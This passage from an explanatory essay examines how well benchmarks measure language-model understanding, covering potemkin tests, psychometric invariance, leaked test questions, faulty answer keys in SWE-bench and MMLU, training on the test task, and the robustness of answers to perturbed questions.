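The averages are harder to interpret, because they combine very different results. In the generating task, the models' average error was about 71% in game theory and 16% for psychological biases. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory item, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of biases. One of the game theory prompts required a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and no number used twice. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake in building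 such a table. Game theory also accounts for 630 of the 791 graded edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects performance in game theory.

The error rate for classifying had the opposite pattern. It was highest for biases, at about 35%, and lowest for game theory, at about 21%. For the biases, the models had to decide whether posters on the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed biases such as naive cynicism. The right answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the errors may be disagreements about a stranger's state of mind.

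### Is a definition a good keystone?

People can also define things they can't apply, an objection raised in the LessWrong essay. If students often recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then can't find one, the definition was never a keystone for people, and a model that does the same has no potemkin by the paper's own standard. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a human comparison group. They offer examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make, but they chose them to illustrate the point. The essay's guess is that people would do better than the models. I suspect most teachers would agree about the rhyming task but be less sure about the payoff table.

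The researchers anticipated part of this objection and simulated a stricter keystone, which required up to four correct classifications as well as a correct definition. They then checked whether the model answered ten further questions about the concept correctly. Models got all ten right 19% of the time when the keystone was the definition alone and 40% of the time when it included four classifications, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a modest improvement. But ten correct answers is a lot to require. If mistakes are independent, a model that is right 85% of the time gets ten in a row only 20% of the time, and one that is right 91% of the time does so 39% of the time. So the low pass rates are compatible with fairly high accuracy on each question, and the added classifications did help identify the concepts that a model could use.

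A correct definition is probably weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. Many textbooks and websites define a haiku, for example, and models learn from that text, so a model can reproduce the definition without having to work anything out.

### The automated procedure

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human graders. They gave a model a question from MMLU, and if it answered correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and produce a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then graded the answers in a fresh conversation. The researchers counted a potemkin each time it rejected an answer that was meant to be right or accepted one that was meant to be wrong. The overall rate was 0.62, which is again doubled, so the models graded answers contrary to how they were meant 31% of the time.

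The researchers call this a lower bound because the procedure misses an error whenever a model accepts its own wrong answer. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and they count either mistake as misunderstanding. In their example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that the two were third cousins, and then marked that answer as incorrect.

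This looks more like a lower bound on mistakes than on misunderstandings. A model that understands what a third cousin is can still miscount the generations. A model can also fail to introduce an error into an answer when told to. If it then correctly accepts the answer, the procedure counts this as a potemkin.

A simpler check produced a quite different ranking. The researchers had each model write an example or a counterexample of a concept, then later asked the same model to classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%. But o3-mini did worse on the automated procedure, where 33% of its grades were mismatched, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's. o3-mini may have written harder questions or graded more strictly. Either would raise its rate even if it understood the concepts just as well, so the automated rate is a poor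 way to compare models.

### Repeats on newer models

All the models in the tables date from 2024 or early 2025. There seems to be no published rerun of the original 32 concepts on models from 2026. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) comes closest, applying the idea to a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Because each rule belongs to one small puzzle, a model can't simply recite a textbook definition of it.

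The study tested five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model attempted 400 puzzles in the usual way and also had to use each puzzle's rule in five other ways: write it as a computer program, judge five pairs of grids against it, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the standard puzzles, yet it passed all five further tests almost twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, which scored more than nine points higher on the standard puzzles.

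Some of the drop occurs simply because the model has to pass more tests. A model that passes each test 85% of the time would pass five independent tests 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test and compared two ways of using five attempts. Trying each of the five uses of a rule once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and trying one use five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Without the task of making a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Repeating one question would therefore have revealed most of these failures, leaving few that a separate gap between knowing a rule and using it could explain.

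Beger and colleagues put more weight on a different result. When a model had written a correct program but given a wrong answer elsewhere, the program's output matched the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. But a correct program's output will differ from nearly any wrong answer, so a low figure was almost guaranteed. It doesn't measure how often a model that has stated the rule goes on to break it.

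Writing the rule down was among the hardest tasks, which may be the most useful finding for the keystone debate. In the 2025 study, the models defined almost everything correctly but struggled to use the definitions. With unfamiliar rules, defining was no longer easier than using, which fits the suspicion that models had memorized the famous definitions. The comparison is rough, because a program had to work on hundreds of grids, while a definition of a haiku only had to satisfy a reader. On 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand, the programs were right 6% to 25% of the time, and no model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the puzzles. Many of those failures aren't potemkins, because the model had not worked out the rule in the first place.

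The 2026 study also lacks a proper human baseline. Two or three team members tried each new puzzle in its usual form, but nobody measured how well people do on the other five uses. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Do the same tests measure the same abilities?

Other researchers leave individual concepts aside and compare whole patterns of scores. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) sets out the property they look for, which psychometricians call measurement invariance. With a single ability, the factor model gives the score on item i as

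score = τᵢ + λᵢ × ability + error

where λᵢ is the item's weight and τᵢ is the score someone would get at an ability of zero. Comparing people with models requires these numbers to be the same for both. If an exam rewards the recall of drug names and a model recalls nearly all of them, its τ is higher on those items, and it will outscore a doctor of equal clinical ability. A weaker form of invariance requires only that the λs match, which means the items hang together in the same way even if one group finds some of them easier.

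Most early work concerned personality. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models on two questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires did not measure similar traits in models and people, and that the models might not have such traits at all. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) examined 50 models on 45 questionnaires and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between the models. A questionnaire about feelings is very different from a chemistry exam, so these results don't settle much about tests of ability.

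For abilities, the usual comparison is with the general factor in human intelligence, which psychologists typically say accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The gap between people and models is less informative than it looks, because they took different tests and because mixing old and new models inflates the general factor, just as it inflates the correlations between benchmarks.

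*CogBattery* (2026) offers a better comparison because it tests models and people on the same tasks. If the tasks have discriminant validity, scores on tasks of the same kind should correlate more closely than scores on tasks of different kinds. The difference between those correlations was 0.158 among 345 people who did five tasks and −0.022, close to zero, among 54 models. The gap of 0.180 between people and models has an interval from −0.102 to 0.371, so it could be due to chance. According to the paper, its test can't show that models lack the abilities.

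*Profiles of Mind* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls the structure of mental processes in people and models "highly similar". It compared people with four models, all of which got perfect scores on the language tasks. Because those scores didn't vary, they can't show how language ability relates to other abilities in models, and four models are too few to estimate how the other abilities relate to each other.

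Item difficulty offers a more direct check, since an exam that measured the same thing in both groups should have the same hard questions for each. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews evidence that models preserve much of the human order from easy to hard, though how much varies widely by subject and by test. This counts equally against treating human exams as interchangeable with tests of models and against dismissing them all. It seems that nobody has yet shown that an ability test works the same way in both groups, and that the studies so far were too small to show that it doesn't.

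### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired person can garble sentences without forgetting any grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, because a machine can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

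The potemkin framework does not allow for occasional slips. An interpretation that differs from the correct one, f\*, on a single text counts as wrong, so a poet who once miscounts a syllable would not understand haikus. The framework also assigns each model one fixed interpretation, although a model may answer the same question differently on another try. GPT-4o's bad rhyme could be such a slip, since the model apparently recognised the mistake when asked about it.

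*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) has a clearer case of a failure that hides knowledge. It gave 14 models four options for each word they had failed to name. After a correction for guessing, the models recognised about 7.6 English words that they could not name for every one that they could neither name nor recognise. In Chinese the ratio was 2.6. A fill-in-the-blank exam would have scored all of these words as unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score under the official harness is a similar case.

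Good performance can also be misleading. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about AI-generated text or images. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, called this a paradox, because people have to understand something before they can write correctly about it. Beger and colleagues cite earlier work on ARC-like puzzles in which some models got the right grid by an unintended shortcut, and others found a plausible rule but failed to apply it.

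Enthusiasts can use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse every failure, and sceptics can use it to dismiss every success as a trick. Some benchmark makers stay out of the argument. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) states that its scores reflect performance rather than competence, despite the word "understanding" in its title. Changing the conditions and seeing whether the result changes is a better way to settle a particular case. If a model names the right drug once it has more time to reason, it had the knowledge. If it still fails with more time, a list of options and a plainer question, the simplest explanation is that it lacks the knowledge.

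For the clinic, missing a gap in the model's ability is more serious than missing an ability that appears only under ideal conditions. Such an ability is of little use to a nurse until someone builds those conditions into the software. But when a good exam score hides a gap, the staff have no reason to look for it.

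## How far do leaked questions and wrong answer keys distort scores?

A model can also score well on a benchmark because it has already seen the questions. Researchers usually publish benchmarks online, where AI companies collect training text. Faulty answer keys distort scores too, by marking right answers as wrong.

### Four routes to the answers

The simplest leak is a verbatim copy. The training text includes the benchmark's own file, or a forum post that quotes a question with its answer, and the model learns to reproduce the copied text.

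Training data can give away the answer to a benchmark item through a paraphrase, a translation, or a copy with the names changed. Often the answer is there even though nobody copied the item. For example, many web pages explain how to check whether a number is prime, so a model has almost certainly seen the solution to any benchmark item that asks for such a check.

Practice is harder to classify, because a developer can train a model on tasks of the same type without using any items from the benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to do this, in which the researchers scored documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and kept the closest-matching 10% of the text. Few people call it cheating when students prepare with past papers in much the same way.

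A model with tools may also look up answers during the test. Some coding benchmarks ask for a fix that a programmer already made in a public project, so a model with web access could find it. Testers can block web access, or read the log afterwards to see whether the model looked up the answer.

Suppose that 20% of a benchmark's items have leaked and that the model gets all of those right. On new questions it is right 70% of the time, which is its true accuracy. Its score will be

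0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76

or 76%. In general, if L is the leaked share and a is the true accuracy, the score is L + (1 − L)a, which is too high by L(1 − a).

| True accuracy | Score with 20% leaked | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 12 |
| 70% | 76% | 6 |
| 90% | 92% | 2 |
| 95% | 96% | 1 |

Strong models gain fewer points because they would have got most of the leaked questions right anyway. But in every row, the leak hides a fifth of the model's mistakes. A clinic that sees a score of 92% will expect 8 mistakes in 100 new questions, but the model will make 10.

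The example assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the rest. If the 70% model would have got 90% of them right anyway, the leak would add only two points. The example also assumes that the model answers every leaked item correctly, which is often false when an item appears only once in trillions of words of training data.

### Searching the training text

Developers look for leaks by searching the training text for long runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. This method misses paraphrases. It also wrongly flags passages that a benchmark quotes from sources such as Wikipedia, which can legitimately be in the training text.

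*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This was feasible because there were so few training tasks to check. The text a large model first learns from is vastly bigger, and most developers don't let outsiders see it. *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2025) argues that developers should publish the overlap, or the training data itself, whenever they report results on a public test.

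### The order test

Outsiders can detect some leaks without access to the training text. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, did this by using the order in which a benchmark's makers published its items. Because this order is usually arbitrary, a model has no basis for assigning it a higher probability than a shuffled order unless it was trained on the published file, in which case it will.

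The tester joins all the items in the published order and records the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, then does the same for many random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (shuffles + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p is 1/100. A tester who flags models only when p is 0.05 or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of clean ones, provided the published order is arbitrary. Getting very small p-values would take billions of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also tried a faster version. They cut the file into 50 pieces, measured how much more probable the published order was than the average shuffle in each piece, and tested whether the mean difference was above zero.

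To measure the method's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text in which they had planted ten test sets. The faster version of the method detected all seven sets planted at least ten times, with p-values below one in a billion, but missed all three planted once. In a further experiment, detection became fairly dependable at around four copies. Missing a single copy may not matter much, since the researchers cite earlier work in which test data that appeared once in training barely affected scores.

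The bigger limitation is that the test detects only training on the benchmark file itself. It misses paraphrases, practice on similar questions, and questions scattered across forum posts, because these don't teach a model the published order. Testers also need the probabilities that the model assigns to text they choose, which companies often don't provide. Even a positive result doesn't show how much the leak raised the score.

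Oren and colleagues ran the test on four public models, the newest from 2023, and found little sign of wholesale leaks across eight benchmarks. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. Oren and colleagues consider even this result borderline, because they ran so many tests that a few low p-values were likely by chance.

### GSM1k, a newly written parallel test

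Another approach is to write a new exam that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people with no help from language models. (Changing the names or numbers in the existing questions is cheaper, but tests something slightly different.)

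A parallel test is only informative if it is as hard as the original, so the researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8K on the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. They also checked the result. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models that predate GSM8K, and so can't have trained on it, did about equally well on both tests.

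The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Phi and Mistral models did worse on it at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Some versions of Claude did slightly better on the new test. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

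Leaked items seem to explain only part of the drops in score. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems, or had used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release.

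The small drops for the strongest models are good evidence that those models could do grade-school arithmetic, but weaker evidence that the questions hadn't leaked. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gains only one point if a fifth of the items leak, and with tests of this size a gap of one or two points could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen some of the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to keep leaked questions out of only its largest model.

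Parallel tests can't detect practice that helps equally on both tests. They also go out of date. The GSM1k results are from the spring and summer of 2024, and to test commercial models the researchers had to send the new questions to the companies that run them.

### Questions from before and after the cutoff

An easier way to check for leaked questions is to compare a model's accuracy on problems published before and after its training text ends. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, allows this by grouping its problems by release date. A sudden fall in accuracy on the newer problems suggests that the model had seen the older ones or their solutions.

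The newer problems may be harder, though, and a problem published last week can be a reworded version of one from 2015. Developers also sometimes train a model further on more recent material, which makes the cutoff hard to determine.

A related method compares items that resemble the training text with items that don't. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found score gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the items most and least similar to the training text on two older coding benchmarks. Those gaps are far larger than GSM1k's. But common programming exercises are probably easier as well as more widely discussed, so some of the difference would remain even if nothing had leaked.

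### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified combined leaked answers with faulty marking. Each of its tasks is a real problem report from one of 12 open-source software projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a patch. A program then runs hidden tests on the patched code. Some check that the problem is gone and others that nothing else has broken, and the model must pass them all. (Whether a maintainer would accept the patch is another matter.)

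The word "Verified" refers to a clean-up in 2024. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. For the next year and a half, developers routinely quoted scores on those 500 when they released a model. Then the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

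OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required implementation details that the problem report didn't give. One task, for example, could be passed only with a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report didn't mention. A further 5.1% had other problems.

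The 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for o3. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If none of these could be solved honestly, no model could fairly score above 83.6%. The leading models were already within three points of that.

Some models solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. The model's private reasoning included the memorized detail that the software had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. Memorized public history of a project is therefore most useful on the faulty tasks, where skill alone isn't enough.

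OpenAI then checked for leaks more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem report, for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only the task's ID number.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to stop too, saying that improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The recitations leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the models could recite, and a model that can recite a repair might have been able to work it out without having seen it. The audit is stronger evidence of faulty tests, which it counted, than of how much the leaks raised scores.

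### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. When it checked that benchmark for leaks, it had found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete repair. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI stopped recommending it after five months.

The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

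An earlier independent audit, published on LessWrong as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of Pro's tasks were unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, perhaps partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. Lax tests raise scores, while unfairly strict tests lower them.

The best model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the audit's agents flagged as broken, because its 80.3% score means it passed about 587 tasks and only 531 were not flagged. Going by the agents' labels, lax tests can account for about 30 of these passes. In the rest, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or the task may have been less broken than the agents judged.

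Developers have known about the risk for some time. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 both reported SWE-bench Pro scores with a note about possible memorization. He objects that OpenAI never released its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate scores without the broken tasks. Some people have since switched to DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench, which *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* already lists as benchmarks to criticise.

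### Errors in other answer keys

Multiple-choice keys are easier to get right than software tests, but they contain mistakes too. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty. Some had the wrong answer in the key, and others were unclear or had more than one right answer.

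If the answer key were wrong on all of the 6.5%, a model that knew every answer would score 93.5%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score about 84%. The leading models now score above 90%, so errors in the key may account for much of their shortfall from a perfect score. A model that scored 97% would be suspect, because it would have to match some of the key's wrong answers.

Even grade-school arithmetic problems are harder to write than they look. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 draft problems for GSM1k, and only 1,419 remained after a first review and a check that a second person got the same answer.

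### Is practice a kind of leak?

Practice may have distorted comparisons between models more than leaked items have. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to mention mixing practice questions into the training text. They fitted the formula

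accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

where C is the computing power used to train the model, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which had been guessing and gained ten points or more.

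Before the extra training, the newer models apparently led because they had become better at multiple choice. It is unlikely that they led because they had memorized test items and that the extra training let the older models catch up by other means. A further experiment used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, where testers normally take the answer that the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. The newer models had no lead in that format, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D, as in MMLU. Memorized answers should have helped in either format.

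Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard practice as misconduct, and they doubt that developers could avoid it. Their results don't show that progress had stopped, because they compare models at equal computing power and newer models often use much more. For the clinic, the kind of practice matters. Learning to pick a letter from a list doesn't help with patients, but extra practice in working out drug doses might be what the clinic wants, even if the developer's motive was a higher score.

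### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote that study, has spent years studying why benchmarks have been useful despite these problems. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), he asks how researchers made so much progress while reusing public test sets that statisticians would have kept private. He argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is the ranking of models, rather than the scores.

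The best evidence comes from image recognition. In a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay announcing the book, Hardt explains that a model's accuracy changes a great deal from one set of images to another, even when the sets are similar, but that the ranking of the models usually stays the same. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the leading designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

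Model rankings can stay the same when scores are distorted, because many distortions affect all the models in much the same way. A harder set of images lowers every score, and a wrong answer key penalises every model that gets the item right. Rankings can therefore hold even when the key contains many errors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a team with unreliable annotators does best to spend its budget on more items, with one answer each, rather than pay several people to check the same item.

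Hardt does not think this stability carries over to today's language models. The ImageNet models all trained on the same images, while language models train on different and mostly secret text, so a worse model can rank higher because its developer prepared it better for the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking also causes problems, as combining votes does in an election. Adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable."

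He proposes preparing every model equally before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between two rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models as released, tau averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ordered roughly one pair in four differently. After each model had trained on practice material for the benchmark in question, the average rose to 0.76, or about one pair in eight.

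All 61 models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the method needs a supply of practice questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets similar agreement between two mathematics tests without that supply. Both methods rank models by how good they could become after further training, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work. But a clinic that uses a model without further training needs to know how good it is now, with whatever practice its developer gave it.

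Rankings are least trustworthy near the top, where readers look most closely. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published results from eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores of adjacent agents among the ten best coding agents differed by less than the errors in the tests. Correcting those errors changed the order of adjacent agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did. A ranking may separate strong agents from weak ones and still be useless for choosing between second and third place.

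### Which claims need the actual score?

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* argues that the critics and defenders of benchmarks are both right because they use scores for different purposes. Some uses require only a ranking of models, such as checking whether a new training method works better than the old one, deciding which of five models a clinic should try first, or finding out whether this year's models are better at chemistry than last year's. These comparisons are sound if the models had similar preparation and the gap between their scores is larger than the errors in the test.

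To judge whether a model has reliable expertise, a clinic needs to know how often it makes mistakes. Claims such as "it is right 90% of the time" and "it is accurate enough to use without a second opinion" depend on that number, and even the best of five models may make many mistakes. Wrong answer keys make a model look worse than it is, and leaked questions make it look better. The clinic can't assume that the two effects cancel out, because it rarely knows the size of either.

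The claim that a model outperforms doctors depends on the model's score being accurate. Leaked questions and practice with the format raise that score but don't help a doctor who sits the same exam unprepared. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will score 76% if a fifth of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. It would then beat a doctor who scores 73%, even though the doctor would do better on new questions.

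## Do correct answers survive changes to the question?

A doctor who knows the right treatment will choose it whether it comes first or last in a list of options. If a model answers questions correctly only in their published form, its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a patient. Researchers check for this by altering questions and comparing the answers. The conclusions they can draw depend on the kind of change they make and how they count the results.

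### Three kinds of change

Paraphrasing a question, reordering its options or adding an irrelevant remark should not change the correct answer. If the model's answer changes anyway, at least one of its two answers is wrong. A stable answer proves less, because a model that always picked the best-known disease on the list would be just as stable.

Other changes should alter the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gives the example of a 50-kilogram man with a suspected blood clot in the lung, who needs a first dose of 1,500 units of heparin. If he weighed 100 kilograms, he would need 3,000. A model that had only memorized the exam question would still answer 1,500, so this kind of change tests whether the model uses the facts it is given. A good model should rarely change its answer after a negligible edit and often change it after a strong one, and *Enhancing Assessment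 of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) scores these two abilities separately.

A tester can also try different alterations of a question until the model gets one wrong. This proves that the failure exists, which matters to anyone who has to fix the model or expects hostile users. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into it.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

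The best-known test of this sort is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. When the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Apple's summary of the paper reports drops of up to 65%. The researchers hypothesized that models can't reason logically and instead replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

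Later work has weakened both findings. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, using statistics that account for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in 4 of those 8. Trouble with large numbers is a weakness in arithmetic rather than reasoning. However, all 20 models were small, and with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily fall short of significance.

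*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on LessWrong, repeated the test of irrelevant clauses with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so Opus wrote 945 new ones, and accuracy dropped about as much as in the original paper. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the new clauses as truly irrelevant. One rejected clause stated that three of a basketball player's shots had later been ruled two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which a sensible reader would take into account. With the 117 irrelevant clauses, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

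A language model did the sorting, so it may have kept the clauses that are less likely to mislead language models. But when a second model did the sorting, it kept about three times as many, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. The 2024 results are now a poor guide to how strong models handle school arithmetic.

### Counting flips

Many of these studies report a flip rate, which measures how often answers change. Some researchers count every change, but the share of initially correct answers that become wrong is more useful to a clinic. This number is easy to misread because some answers change even when the question doesn't. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting any question right each time it is asked, and it gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. If the tester asks all 1,000 again without changing a word, the model will miss about 90 of the 900, a flip rate of 10%. It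 will also get about 90 of the other 100 right, so its accuracy will still be about 90%.

In general, if p is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, the expected flip rate with no change at all is

1 − (average of p²) / (average of p)

For the model above, this is 1 − 0.81/0.9, or 10%. For a model that always gets the same 900 questions right and the same 100 wrong, it is 1 − 0.9/0.9, or zero. Both models score 90%, so a tester can't calculate the expected flip rate from the score alone and has to measure it by running the unchanged questions twice.

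*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) includes such a control. The researchers tested whether a small model's word choices change when a computer processes a text in a batch with others instead of alone. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices, while a second identical run changed none. Without the identical run, they could not have attributed the 62 changes to batching. The result also means that setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which turns off its deliberate randomness, doesn't guarantee identical answers from a service that batches customers' requests.

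Rewording a prompt can change a model's results more than rerunning the same prompt does. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on making requests to software tools. Rerunning them with the same instructions changed the result on 0.7% to 2.7% of the items. Rewording the instructions produced standard deviations of 5 to 21 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for reruns of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

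A flip rate that counts only lost answers misses those that change from wrong to right. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that find buttons and menus on a screen. Changing the visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, 378 for the worse and 320 for the better, and the net change was indistinguishable from zero. Counting flips in both directions can still mislead if the count includes switches from one wrong answer to another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two small models each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8.

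### Medical questions with pictures

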